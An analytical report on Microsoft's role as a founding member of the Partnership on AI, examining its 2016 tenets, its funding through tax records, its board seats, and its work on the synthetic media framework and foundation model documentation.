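# Microsoft as a founding member of the Partnership on AI

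## Establishing what Microsoft promised in 2016

The Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society (the Partnership, or PAI) is a US nonprofit organisation that studies the effects of artificial intelligence and recommends good practice to those who build and use it. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind (an AI laboratory Google bought in 2014), IBM and Microsoft announced it in New York on 28 September 2016. Apple was still in talks with the group that day and joined in January 2017. The Partnership on AI's *PAI annual report 2025* (2026) lists more than a hundred members, including Microsoft. The Partnership calls its members Partners, and its board approves each one.

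Microsoft's promises as a founder are in two short documents from launch day: a joint press release and a list of eight principles that the Partnership calls its tenets. Neither is a contract, and neither contains a promise that Microsoft made alone.

### What the founding companies announced

TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016) is a copy of the press release, in which the companies promised to conduct research, recommend best practices and publish their research under an open licence. The subjects included ethics, fairness, privacy, collaboration between people and AI systems, and the technology's reliability. Each founder would contribute money and research resources, and the board would have equal numbers of corporate and outside members. According to the Partnership on AI's older *About Us* page, the organisation would also explain AI's benefits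 and costs to the public, run a forum open to people from law, government and civil liberties groups, and support socially useful projects that university and company laboratories were neglecting.

The founders were rivals, but their researchers had been talking informally for years, according to Guruduth Banavar of IBM. In WGBH's *Tech Giants Team Up to Tackle the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), an NPR report, he described the Partnership as a chance to make those conversations formal. The industry had no common standards at the time, and Subbarao Kambhampati, president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told the same reporter that companies had sometimes had to make up their own best practices. One of the report's examples of AI going wrong was a Microsoft Twitter chatbot that learned from its conversations and quickly became offensive.

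Parloff (2016), in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, judged that the venture also aimed, at least partly, to defuse public concern about AI. According to Statt, in *Facebook, Google, and Microsoft team up to pacify fears about AI*, Eric Horvitz, who led for Microsoft, told journalists that recent hyperbole about AI's dangers, which he called an "echo chamber of anxiety", had helped push him and his colleagues to act. Statt also pointed to the prospect of government regulation that might slow AI development, but Horvitz did not give that as a reason.

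Academics welcomed the news, some in the hope of research funding. Hager (2016), in *World's Largest Technology Companies Create Historic Partnership on AI*, noted that industry supplied only about 10% of computing research funding and hoped the Partnership would bring new resources. Horvitz contributed to that post, so it is not fully independent.

### Eric Horvitz's part in the founding

Horvitz was a technical fellow at Microsoft and ran its research laboratory in Redmond. *The Biggest Companies in AI Partner to Keep AI Safe* (Conn, 2016) reported that he co-chaired the new body with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016) gives his title as "Interim Co-Chair".

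He gave his fullest account of his reasons in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants' Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. He said that a company with slightly better algorithms wins more attention, which drives everyone to work faster, and that research on the social consequences had not kept up. He worried about hidden bias in training data, which a system's designers may not notice until someone points out a bad decision. He also worried about systems that cannot explain their decisions, for example when a doctor wants to know why a program has marked a patient as likely to return to hospital. He suggested that the Partnership might look for the best ways to find bias in data, or pay outside researchers to do it.

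In the same interview, Horvitz described the planned body as "fiercely independent". The Partnership had no outside directors yet, and the companies it was meant to be independent of had pledged an undisclosed sum to fund it for several years. Whether it became independent depends on what later happened to its funding and board.

Horvitz told Xconomy that he had felt "extremely empowered" to make decisions on Microsoft's behalf as the founders wrote the tenets, so the company cannot easily dismiss them as a research scientist's private views. As drafts went back and forth, he sensed that lawyers at some of the other companies were considering what the words might mean for business. Their review may help to explain why so much of the wording is soft, though Horvitz did not think anyone felt that the final text was a compromise.

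On 29 September, the day after the launch, Microsoft (2016) announced a new AI and Research Group of more than 5,000 computer scientists and engineers under Harry Shum, a veteran of the company's research and search divisions. Most of this was reorganisation, which joined Microsoft's research arm to product teams such as those behind the Bing search engine and the Cortana voice assistant. The group's purpose was to put AI into everything the company sold. The announcement did not mention the Partnership, though this proves little because companies tend to keep a press release to one subject. The size of the group still gives some idea of where Microsoft's AI effort was going that week.

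### The pledge not to lobby

The founders wrote in the press release that the Partnership "does not intend to lobby government or other policymaking bodies". This is a statement of intention that covers only the Partnership. The companies kept their own lobbying power, as Xconomy observed at the time.

The pledge did little to constrain Microsoft, as Horvitz's testimony to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 November 2016 shows. The Senate Commerce Committee had listed him under his Partnership title, but in his written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), he told the senators that he was speaking for Microsoft. He recommended that governments, industry and civil society work out ethical guidelines together. He added that more formal industry standards might make sense later, provided they "do not impede innovation and progress". None of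 this broke the pledge, since Horvitz could hold both positions and choose which one to speak from.

The Partnership has since moved closer to government. Its first executive director told a House subcommittee that it was "not a lobbying organization" but did intend to be "a resource to policymakers" (Lyons (2018), in *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*). The timeline on the Partnership on AI's *Progress Through Partnership* page dates the organisation's entry into policy work to 2023 and lists, under 2025, its help in drafting the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. On its current *About Us* page, the Partnership says it is not a trade group or advocacy organisation, and a few lines later it lists informing public policy as one of its tasks. The founders never defined lobbying, so it is unclear whether helping to draft an official code counts.

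### The eight tenets

The Partnership on AI's *Tenets* page begins by stating that members "believe in and endeavor to uphold" the principles below it. The wording has not changed in substance since Quartz's *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM and Microsoft created a partnership* printed it on launch day. An outsider could check whether members have kept some of the tenets. Others commit members only to trying, and two express a belief without committing anyone to act.

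| Tenet | Paraphrase | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seek to ensure that AI benefits and empowers as many people as possible | Effort |
| 2 | Educate and listen to the public; ask stakeholders (people and groups with an interest in AI) for feedback, inform them and answer their questions | Checkable |
| 3 | Commit to open research and discussion on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications | Checkable |
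| 4 | AI research and development should involve, and be accountable to, a broad range of stakeholders | Belief |
| 5 | Engage with stakeholders in business and include their representatives, so that members understand the concerns of particular fields | Checkable |
| 6 | Work to maximise AI's benefits and address its challenges, by the five means below | Effort |
| 6, part 1 | Work to protect people's privacy and security | Effort |
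| 6, part 2 | Strive to understand and respect the interests of everyone whom AI may affect | Effort |
| 6, part 3 | Work to keep AI researchers and engineers socially responsible and alert to AI's effects on society | Effort |
| 6, part 4 | Ensure that AI is robust, reliable and trustworthy and operates within secure limits | Effort |
| 6, part 5 | Oppose AI that would violate international conventions or human rights; promote safeguards and technologies that do no harm | Checkable |
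| 7 | People should be able to understand and interpret how AI systems operate, for the purpose of explaining the technology | Belief |
| 8 | Strive for cooperation, trust and openness among AI scientists and engineers | Effort |

Tenet 5 looks like the easiest to check, because an organisation either has representatives of a group or does not, but the stakeholders it covers are businesses. The promise of board seats for academics and other outsiders is in the press release, and tenet 4, on accountability to a broad range of stakeholders, is only a belief. Tenets 2 and 5 also describe things the Partnership does as an organisation, so it could keep both while Microsoft did nothing.

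The human rights clause in tenet 6 is different because it applies to a member's own business. An outsider can compare Microsoft's products and contracts with human rights law. But the meaning of "opposing" is open to argument. It might mean refusing to build systems that would violate human rights, or only speaking out against them. On launch day, Statt thought the clause appeared to cover automated weapons and surveillance, but could not see how the group would stop its members from taking defence contracts or working on AI for the police.

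Part 4 of the same tenet is a borderline case. In practice it is a promise of effort, because without a standard of reliability nobody can say when a company has failed. But "ensuring" that AI is reliable sounds like the promise of a result, which is stronger than "working to" or "striving". In Tenet 7, the founders wanted people to understand AI systems "for purposes of explaining the technology", which is much less than a right to learn why an AI system turned you down for a loan.

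### What the tenets leave out

The tenets set no deadline and no measure of success, and they do not require members to report what they have done. The public has no procedure for complaining about a member, and a member that breaks a tenet faces no penalty.

The founders intended at least the last of these. Quartz reported that Horvitz and Suleyman told journalists on launch day that the Partnership was not a regulator and would not sanction a company that violated its principles. "We're really not here to serve those kinds of functions," Suleyman said in Statt's account; the companies were there to learn from one another, including about the areas where they were struggling. This reasoning has some merit, since a company is less likely to admit a failure to a body that can punish it. Yet on the same day, in *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016)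 promised new models of "accountability" without explaining who would hold whom to account.

Later documents do not fill the gap. The Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance* page explains how the board admits a Partner, but describes no way to complain about one or discipline one. The Partnership now seems to see the problem, writing on its anniversary page that its second decade requires "not just commitments, but evidence that they're being kept". At a forum in Geneva in July 2026, it announced a public tracker where organisations can share their actions and results, and an independent yearly assessment, according to its *Responsible AI Takes Shape* (2026). The tracker will open to the public in spring 2027, according to a Partnership press release. Contributions are by invitation, and the Partnership is organising the tracker around its strategic plan rather than the tenets,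 so Microsoft will still have no duty to report on what it endorsed in 2016.

The tenets formally remain in force, but the Partnership seems to have let them fade without repealing them. In the PDF of its 2025 annual report, it credits its community with helping it to "uphold the tenets that guide us". The matching sentence in the web version, *Annual Report 2025*, lacks the word "tenets", and the current *About Us* page lists a mission, a vision and four values (justice, trust, respect and compassion) but no tenets. Microsoft has remained a Partner throughout, so it is fair to hold the company to the tenets for the whole decade.

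### Four questions for judging the commitment

No official body judges whether Microsoft kept its promises, so anyone assessing this has to rely on the public record. The first question is whether Microsoft paid, because the founders' most concrete promise was to provide money and research resources, and payments to a US nonprofit can usually be traced through tax returns and donor lists.

Microsoft's name on a list of Partners is weak evidence that it took part. Staff who joined working groups, or case studies the company wrote about its own products, would be better evidence.

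Whether Microsoft's own practice changed is the hardest question to answer, because the Partnership was not the only influence on the company. Horvitz and Brad Smith, Microsoft's chief counsel, set up an internal ethics committee called Aether in the same year, as Horvitz recalled in Masters of Scale's *Flourishing in the age of AI*. Aether wrote six principles of its own and later reviewed hundreds of cases. Any improvement in Microsoft's behavior after 2016 might be due to Aether, the Partnership, or neither.

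The human rights clause is the main test of whether Microsoft acted against the tenets. The Partnership has no body to rule on breaches, so the answer depends on what Microsoft built and sold and on how strictly one reads the word "opposing".

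## Tracing Microsoft's money and its seat on the board

The Partnership on AI says on its transparency page that Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google/DeepMind and IBM supported it at the outset with multi-year grants. Every for-profit Partner also makes a charitable contribution each year after joining. Microsoft is still a Partner, so it has presumably kept contributing.

The amount Microsoft has given the Partnership is unknown, because neither the Partnership's tax returns nor its transparency page gives a figure for Microsoft alone in any year. This is normal, since US law lets a public charity leave donors' names out of the public copy of its return. Some donors publish their gifts anyway. The MacArthur Foundation's page *Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society* lists a grant of $750,000 made in 2025 for three years and two months, or about $237,000 a year.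 Unless Microsoft publishes a similar figure, the best anyone can do is work out the size of the Partnership's large gifts and estimate where Microsoft's might fall among them.

### Rules for company money

The Partnership treats its "primary" corporate funding as general operating support, which it may spend on anything within its mission. Legally, these gifts are charitable contributions, and the donor gets no goods or services in return. The Partnership says it does this to keep companies from gaining undue influence over its agenda or particular programs. Under this rule, Microsoft could not, for example, pay for a study of facial recognition and set its terms.

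The Partnership does not define "primary", so other corporate money could be given for a set purpose. A company that cannot direct how its gift is spent can still choose not to renew it. But the accounts broadly fit the claim. In its *Form 990* for 2020, its yearly return to the tax authority, the Partnership reported year-end net assets (what it owns minus what it owes) of $12.0 million. Donors had restricted only about $1.3 million of that. This is a rough check because the figure combines money from companies and foundations.

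### Revenue since 2017

The news organisation ProPublica collects the tax returns of US nonprofits, and its page *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* lists the Partnership's totals for every year since 2017.

| Year | Revenue | Expenses | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | $7,453,964 | $828,215 | $6,625,749 |
| 2018 | $10,248,956 | $2,988,025 | $13,886,680 |
| 2019 | $6,144,178 | $7,247,495 | $12,783,363 |
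| 2020 | $7,720,140 | $8,483,594 | $12,019,909 |
| 2021 | $6,018,330 | $8,477,867 | $9,560,372 |
| 2022 | $6,581,231 | $8,001,974 | $8,139,629 |
| 2023 | $6,455,261 | $8,001,683 | $6,593,207 |
| 2024 | $9,023,889 | $8,372,133 | $7,244,963 |

The Partnership took in about $59.6 million from all sources over the eight years. It raised $17.7 million in the first two years and spent only $3.8 million, as one would expect if the founding companies' multi-year grants arrived early. It then ran a deficit for five straight years and used up more than half its reserve before returning to surplus in 2024.

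These are small sums for the companies involved. The Partnership had 28 employees in 2024, while Microsoft's AI group already had more than 5,000 in 2016. Even if Microsoft had funded the Partnership entirely, the expense would have been a small part of its AI spending.

Contributions made up $8,378,072, or 93%, of the Partnership on AI's 2024 revenue, and most of the rest was rent. Its *Form 990* for that year divides the contributions into two amounts, $5,000,000 and $3,378,072. These amounts don't show how much came from companies and how much from foundations, because the form sorts contributions by kind, such as membership dues, government grants and all other gifts, and has no line for companies as a group.

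The Partnership on AI reports that 53% of its 2025 revenue was corporate and 47% philanthropic. If total revenue was about the same as in 2024, companies together gave roughly $4.8 million. Microsoft was one of many possible contributors, since the Partners also include Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM, Intel, JPMorganChase, Mastercard, Meta, OpenAI and Sony.

### How large the biggest gifts were

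One table in the 2024 return allows a closer estimate. To keep its status as a publicly supported charity, the Partnership has to show that it does not depend too heavily on a few donors. Usually, at least a third of its support over five years must count as public. Each donor's gifts count only up to 2% of total support, and the charity must subtract any excess. The cap does not apply to gifts from governments or other publicly supported charities.

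The Partnership's total support for 2020 to 2024 was $35,043,668, which put the line at about $700,873 per donor over the five years. The amounts donors gave above the line totaled $14,988,559. Subtracting them left the Partnership with public support of 52.39%, comfortably over the threshold. Still, the subtracted amounts were about 43% of its total support, so large donors mattered a great deal.

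The return does not give the number of donors who passed the line. If that number is N, their combined gifts were:

N × $700,873 + $14,988,559

Dividing by N and then by five gives the average gift per donor per year.

| Assumed donors above the line | Combined gifts, 2020–2024 | Average per donor per year |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | $19.2 million | $640,000 |
| 12 | $23.4 million | $390,000 |
| 26 | $33.2 million | $255,000 |

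The figures of six and twelve large donors are assumptions. Six is the number of founding corporate funders if Google and DeepMind count as one, and twelve is double that. There can't have been more than 26 large donors, because the combined gifts of 27 would exceed the $33.3 million in contributions that the Partnership received. The average large donor therefore gave at least $255,000 a year.

These averages are not estimates of Microsoft's gift. Some of the large donors may be foundations. An older version of the Partnership on AI's transparency page listed six philanthropic funders, including the MacArthur, Ford, Knight and Sloan foundations. Microsoft may have given far more than the average, or it may have given less than the large-donor threshold of about $140,000 a year.

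The Partnership's 2020 return lists the amounts given by fourteen contributors but leaves their names blank. The largest gave $1.1 million and the smallest $300,000. Together they gave about $7.05 million, or 97% of the year's contributions, and all other contributors combined gave less than $250,000. So if the Partnership recorded a gift from Microsoft for 2020, Microsoft was either one of the fourteen or gave less than $250,000.

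Seven of the fourteen gave exactly $400,000, which looks like a standard rate. The founding companies and Apple also number seven if Google and DeepMind paid separately, so it is reasonable to guess that Microsoft was one of the seven. But Google and DeepMind may have paid together, and other large corporate Partners may have paid the same rate.

### Counting the board

The founders promised a balanced board, and according to the Partnership on AI, its bylaws require equal numbers of directors from for-profit companies and non-profit organisations. The founders had planned ten seats. Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft would have one each, Google and DeepMind would share one, and five would go to outsiders. Apple took a sixth company seat when it joined in January 2017, so the board needed a sixth outsider, bringing the total to twelve.

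The 2017 return fits this rule. ProPublica lists twelve directors for that year, six of them from the companies. One of the other six was Dario Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Because OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, he could sit on the nonprofit side even though his employer was competing with the founders to build AI. The rule sorts directors by their organisation's legal form, which is not always a good guide to its interests.

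The board seems to have become unbalanced the next year. The 2018 list has all six company directors but only three of the outsiders: Jason Furman, Carol Rose and Eric Sears. Amodei, Subbarao Kambhampati and Deirdre Mulligan are gone, with no replacements. If the list is complete, companies had twice as many directors as everyone else for at least part of the period. The Partnership describes the rule as applying to sitting directors, so a vacant non-profit seat does not count towards the balance.

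An undated roster on the Partnership on AI's old website gives the directors' employers. It must be from about 2021, because it has Rebecca Finlay as acting executive director, and her predecessor left in January of that year. Seven of the thirteen directors came from companies and five from universities, a foundation and civil society groups. The thirteenth was Finlay herself. The numbers are equal only if you make two adjustments:

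- Google and DeepMind each had a person on the list, and these two have to count as one. This is fair, since the companies share a seat.
- Finlay has to count as a non-profit director. That is harder to accept as outside representation, because the board approves the chief executive's salary.

Sears, a director on the non-profit side of the board, also came from a funder, the MacArthur Foundation, and was vice chair for at least six years, up to 2023. Unlike Microsoft, the foundation had no AI products to protect.

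The board had grown again by the end of 2024, when the Partnership on AI had 19 voting members, according to its most recent available return. Because 19 is odd, an equal split is possible only if one director is not counted. That director is probably Finlay, since the return names 18 others, nine of whom would have to come from companies. Directors' employers are not required on the form, so the return can't be used to confirm that the board met its own rule.

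Seventeen of the 19 directors counted as independent. The tax authority's test is mainly whether a director is paid by the charity or does business with it, so a Microsoft employee can qualify.

### Microsoft's directors

Microsoft has had a director in every year for which there is a return. Eric Horvitz started as interim co-chair in 2016 and is listed as chair in each return from 2017 to 2023. The 2024 return lists Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, as an ordinary board member instead of Horvitz, so she took over Microsoft's seat at the end of 2023 or during 2024.

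| Period | Microsoft's director | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Eric Horvitz | Interim co-chair, with Mustafa Suleyman |
| 2017–2023 | Eric Horvitz | Chair |
| 2024 | Natasha Crampton | Board member |

Horvitz's seven years as chair are the strongest evidence of Microsoft's influence over the Partnership. He was chair when it hired its first executive director and for most of its history. But a chair still has to persuade the other directors, and the returns don't show how he used the position.

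Microsoft's formal power on the board has fallen since then. It had one of 12 votes in 2017 and one of 19 in 2024, and it no longer holds the chair. In its 2024 return, the Partnership reported that Crampton worked an average of one hour a week, the same as the other directors listed with her, and received no pay.

Suleyman, the other original co-chair, was at DeepMind when he held the post. He now works at Microsoft, but he appears as a director only in the returns for 2017 and 2018, so his later move did not give the company a second seat.

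### What the directors can decide

The board admits Partners, oversees the Partnership's finances and approves its overall research and strategic framework. The Partnership had 128 Partners in 16 countries in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 24* (2025), and most of them have no director on the board. Microsoft's seat therefore gives it a say in who joins and what the organisation works on that most Partners lack.

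Directors do not decide the content or findings of individual projects. The Partnership on AI says this stops them from dictating results, even when those results go against the founding companies' profits. It also promises that Partners will contribute to its decisions but "never individually dictate" them. If staff wrote a report criticizing a Microsoft product, Crampton would have no authority as a director to change its conclusions.

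She would have a vote on the strategy that determines whether the Partnership takes up such a subject. The equality rule matters most here, assuming the board decides by simple majority. Microsoft cannot set the strategy alone, and the companies together need at least one outside vote. But either the company directors or the outside directors could block a plan if they all voted against it.

The Partnership also has a conflict-of-interest policy, which it summarises in its 2024 return. A director with a financial interest in a proposed transaction or arrangement must disclose that interest to the board. This would cover a plan to buy software from Microsoft. It would less clearly cover a vote on whether to study a practice from which Microsoft makes money, since the Partnership would not be entering into any transaction.

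## Checking what Microsoft did in the Partnership's projects

Public evidence of Microsoft's part in the Partnership's work comes at four levels, from weakest to strongest:

1. Membership: the Partnership lists Microsoft as a Partner.
2. Joint work: Microsoft staff sit on a working group or help to run a project.
3. Reporting: Microsoft endorses a framework or describes in public how it applies one.
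4. Change: Microsoft alters a product or policy because of the Partnership's advice.

The Partnership on AI still lists Microsoft as a Partner. The company has clearly reached the reporting level in one project, on synthetic media (images, video and sound made or altered with AI).

| Project | Subject | Highest level with clear evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Deepfake Detection Challenge (2019) | Software that spots manipulated video | Joint work |
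| ABOUT ML (from 2019) | Documenting machine-learning systems | Membership only |
| Synthetic media framework (2023) | Making and sharing AI-generated media | Reporting |
| Deployment guidance (2023) | Releasing large AI models safely | Joint work, on a 2025 follow-up |

### The synthetic media framework

The Partnership released the framework in February 2023, after a year's work with more than 50 organisations. It has separate advice for three groups:

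- Toolmakers should tell users what their tools can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. They should also provide ways to disclose that a piece of media is synthetic.
- Creators should disclose synthetic elements, especially where people would understand the content differently if they knew. They should be open about how they got consent from the people shown.
- Distributors, such as social media platforms, should disclose synthetic content when they are confident they have detected it, and act quickly if they find they have spread something harmful.

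Disclosure can be direct, like a label people see, or indirect, like data inside a file that software reads. Microsoft belongs to at least two of the groups, since it makes AI image tools and owns LinkedIn, the professional networking site.

Supporters of the Partnership on AI's *Responsible Practices for Synthetic Media* (2023) commit to joining a "community of practice" and contributing a yearly case or analysis that explores the framework in a real product. The Partnership does not audit or certify them.

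Microsoft joined the framework on 14 June 2023, the same day as Meta, according to the Partnership on AI's *PAI Announces Meta and Microsoft to Join Framework for Collective Action* (2023). It was not among the ten supporters named at the launch, who included Adobe, the BBC, OpenAI and TikTok. Eric Horvitz gave Microsoft's endorsement as its chief scientific officer. He also chaired the Partnership's board at the time, so he was not an outsider.

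### Microsoft's case study on LinkedIn

Microsoft was one of the 18 organisations that submitted case studies. The Partnership on AI (2024) published Microsoft's on 19 November 2024, in a second batch that also included cases from Meta, the image-verification company Truepic, the child safety nonprofit Thorn and researchers at Stanford. That was seventeen months after Microsoft joined, which is slow for a yearly duty, although Microsoft may have submitted its case well before then.

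According to the Partnership on AI's *How Microsoft and LinkedIn gave users detailed context about media*, the engineers had to decide which technical details about a picture or video to show people to help them understand where it came from. LinkedIn takes these details from Content Credentials, signed records that cameras or editing programs attach to files to describe how someone made or edited them. The records follow a technical standard by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of media and technology companies.

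The result is a small "CR" label in the corner of any upload that carries the record. According to *Labeling AI-generated content is not as easy as it seems* (Kahn, 2024), users who click on the label see which tool made the content, who signed the record and when, and whether AI generated all or part of the image.

In its answers to the Partnership's questionnaire, LinkedIn was fairly open about the system's weaknesses. Few creators used the standard, and users did not know what "CR" meant. Microsoft's own research had found that people could understand a label quite differently depending on whether it used the word "certified", "verified" or "signed by". The system also had security problems, since a creator could put false information into the record before signing it, or someone could take a screenshot of LinkedIn's display, edit it and post the fake elsewhere.

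Claire Leibowicz, who ran the Partnership's work on AI and media, told Kahn that Microsoft and LinkedIn deserved credit for their candour and for sharing some of their internal debates. Her view is reasonable, since a company that only wanted good publicity would have had little reason to explain how to defeat its own label, but the case is still Microsoft's account of its own product.

### What the Partnership concluded

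*Safeguarding Trust and Dignity in the Age of AI-Generated Media* (Leibowicz and Cardona, 2025) groups its recommendations from the 18 supporters' cases under seven themes. It gives no separate verdict on Microsoft and describes the cases as a limited sample.

Several of the recommendations fit what LinkedIn had done or struggled with. Leibowicz and Cardona advised companies to give people context about a file, using systems like Content Credentials, instead of only labeling it "AI" or leaving it unlabeled. They wanted platforms to use consistent symbols, which would reduce the confusion over "CR". They also called for long-running public education, because all the cases suggested that disclosure fails when people don't know what it means.

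They also recommended that companies publish regular compliance reports and consider outside verification where the stakes are high. Neither was a condition of supporting the framework.

On its web page for the analysis, the Partnership on AI makes a stronger claim about the project's effects. It says, for instance, that the work "empowered" an unnamed social media platform to explain synthetic media to its audience. The platform could be LinkedIn, but Meta and TikTok also supported the framework.

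### Testing LinkedIn's labels

Outside tests better show whether LinkedIn does what a distributor should. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted 516 pieces of AI-generated content on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube in 2025. The platforms correctly labelled only 169, about a third. LinkedIn did not respond to requests for comment. Leibowicz told Indicator that the results proved the need for "rigorous verification", which the Partnership had chosen not to carry out on its own supporters.

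LinkedIn did better the following year. For Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, a reporter posted more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, the highest share. YouTube labelled roughly half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images.

LinkedIn was among the best of the five but still missed a third of the test posts. Some of this was outside its control. Meta, for example, did not seem to be adding Content Credentials to media from its own AI tool, and a platform that relies on those credentials cannot identify AI media without them. The audit also tested Microsoft only as a distributor, so it did not show how well Microsoft marks the output of its own image generators.

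### Deepfakes and documentation

Microsoft's work with the Partnership on synthetic media goes back to the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that could spot manipulated videos. Facebook announced it in September 2019 with Microsoft, the Partnership and several universities. Microsoft sat on the Partnership steering committee that oversaw the contest. The contest is good evidence of joint work, but it was for outside developers and did not commit Microsoft to change anything it sold.

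Microsoft's role in ABOUT ML, which gave early guidance on how to document machine-learning systems, is harder to establish. Microsoft researchers helped write "datasheets for datasets", a template for recording how a dataset was collected and what it is fit for, and the project drew on that idea. Jenn Wortman Vaughan, who co-wrote the template, later joined a Partnership working group on documentation. The template came before ABOUT ML, so it is evidence that Microsoft's researchers influenced the Partnership, but it doesn't show whether the company took part in the project or followed its guidance.

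### Guidance on releasing foundation models

In 2023 the Partnership published its voluntary *Deployment Guidance* for companies that release foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI systems that other developers adapt for their own products. The Partnership describes it as a way to turn broad safety principles into practical steps. In a later comparison of policy frameworks, the Partnership said it wants developers to document, among other things, a model's limitations and risks before release, and serious incidents and patterns of use afterwards.

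In *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, Pratt and Tanjaya checked how widely the industry had adopted the recommended practices for after a model's release. They chose one model from each of 12 developers, with Phi-3 representing Microsoft, and searched public documents for evidence of each practice. They rated a practice's adoption "low" if no more than three developers had adopted it by November 2024, and "high" if seven or more had. The ratings describe the field as a whole, so Microsoft has no overall score.

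The examples behind the grades do include some findings about Microsoft:

| Subject | Finding on Microsoft | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How people use its models | Stated that it does not share usage data externally | Google, Mistral and Stability AI said the same; Anthropic published an analysis of a million conversations |
| Environmental effects | Disclosed only the computing power it used | BigCode, IBM and Meta also disclosed energy use and carbon emissions |
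| Effects on work | Published a survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries with LinkedIn | Anthropic and OpenAI also published or supported research |
| Outside research | Ran a fellowship programme on AI and society | Cohere, Google and Meta had programmes of their own |

Microsoft did worst on usage and the environment, both of which the 2023 guidance covers. It has a partial excuse on usage, because Phi-3 is an open model that people can download and run where Microsoft cannot see how they use it. It does not have that excuse on the environment, since a developer can measure the energy it uses in training however it releases the model. The survey on work, though large, featured Copilot, an AI assistant that Microsoft sells.

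Microsoft staff also helped with the study. Vaughan and Alex Kessler sat on its working group, and Amanda Craig Deckard contributed to its early discussions. Pratt and Tanjaya asked all 12 developers to check the facts, and Microsoft was not among the four they listed as not responding. The Partnership kept control of the text and published the unflattering details about one of its founders.

The researchers would have assessed Microsoft whether or not it answered their fact-check, so answering is not quite the same as reporting under a framework. The Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) repeated the exercise with 13 developers and found that the leaders had made significant progress in sharing usage information. It grades the leaders and the rest of the field as groups, so the grades do not show whether Microsoft has caught up.

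### Microsoft's other coalitions

Microsoft also works on standards through groups with a narrower membership or purpose. It founded the Frontier Model Forum with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in July 2023, a month after endorsing the synthetic media framework. The Forum works on the safety of the most advanced models, and its members are companies that build them. The Partnership covers more subjects, and its Partners include civil liberties groups, universities and news organisations.

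On 17 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) launched an AI Transparency Initiative to help businesses reconstruct what happened between a request to an AI system and the result. More than 40 organisations are taking part, and Microsoft named Accenture, Adobe, KPMG, Mastercard and Volvo Cars among them. According to AiSeek's *Microsoft launches AI transparency effort with more than 40 organizations* (2026), the plan has three parts, starting with a larger role in work on AI agent standards at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.

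Microsoft did not name the Partnership among the initiative's five participants, and there is no confirmation that the Partnership has any part in it. Adobe and Mastercard are Partners, but that doesn't make the Partnership a participant. The overlap in subject is still striking, because the Partnership has worked on how to document AI systems since ABOUT ML.

C2PA fits the same pattern. Microsoft helped found it, and engineers can build its standard into cameras, software and websites. The Partnership mostly produces recommendations and brings together people who would not otherwise meet. Microsoft seems to value the Partnership for that work, and to go elsewhere when it wants a technical standard.

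### Did the Partnership cause any of this?

LinkedIn's label matches the Partnership's advice, but the order of events makes it unlikely that the advice was the original cause.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Microsoft builds its first prototype for tracing the origin of media; the Partnership convenes a group on AI-generated media in May |
| 2021 | Microsoft co-founds C2PA |
| June 2022 | Microsoft publishes the second version of its internal Responsible AI Standard |
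| February 2023 | The Partnership releases the synthetic media framework |
| June 2023 | Microsoft endorses the framework |
| May 2024 | LinkedIn says it is committed to helping users identify AI-generated images and video |
| November 2024 | The Partnership publishes the LinkedIn case |

Microsoft's *Media Authenticity Methods in Practice* gives the dates for the prototype and C2PA. The company was committed to the technology behind LinkedIn's label two years before the framework existed. Its internal standard also had a rule that people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, or with one that makes realistic images, sound or video. Pratt and Tanjaya cited that rule as an example of good practice for others.

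LinkedIn introduced the label after Microsoft endorsed the framework, so the framework could still have affected how or when it did so. But there are other explanations for the timing. Horvitz (2024) noted in *Together* that OpenAI, Meta and Google had all announced that week that they would adopt Content Credentials. Microsoft had spent years promoting the standard, so it had good reason to use it on its own platform once its rivals planned to adopt it.

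Endorsing the framework does not seem to be enough to produce good labelling either. Meta endorsed it on the same day as Microsoft, but Instagram labelled about 14% of the images in the second Indicator audit. Pinterest, which is not on the Partnership's list of Partners, did as well as LinkedIn. Five platforms are too few to measure the framework's effect, but these results are no reason to credit it for LinkedIn's lead.

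The two organisations are also hard to separate. Horvitz promoted media provenance at Microsoft while he chaired the Partnership, so ideas could easily have travelled in both directions. In his statement on the LinkedIn case, he credited progress to the adoption of the C2PA standard and said the Partnership's framework supported it.

In its summary of Adobe's case, the Partnership says that the framework gave Adobe guidance on providing disclosure tools, and that Adobe followed it by building disclosure into its Firefly image generator. The Partnership has an interest in showing results, but this claim does connect a piece of advice to a decision about a product, which the summary of Microsoft's case does not. Placing Microsoft at the level of change would require a similar account from the company, ideally an internal document showing what it had planned to do before it took the Partnership's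 advice.

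## Weighing the charge of industry self-regulation

Eric Horvitz, like the critics, has classed the Partnership as self-regulation. In June 2022, when he chaired its board, his lecture slides *AI Advances, Responsibilities, and Governance* (Horvitz, 2022) divided AI governance into four kinds. He put the Partnership under "Corporate self-regulation with sharing of best practices", beside the companies themselves. The other kinds were professional and standards bodies, national law, and international agreements.

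The dispute is therefore more about whether self-regulation adds to law or replaces it than about the term itself. Horvitz says in his slides that fast progress in AI calls for several forms of governance at once. Critics make three complaints, each of which could be true without the others: companies dominate the Partnership, its advice is not binding, and its existence helps to delay laws.

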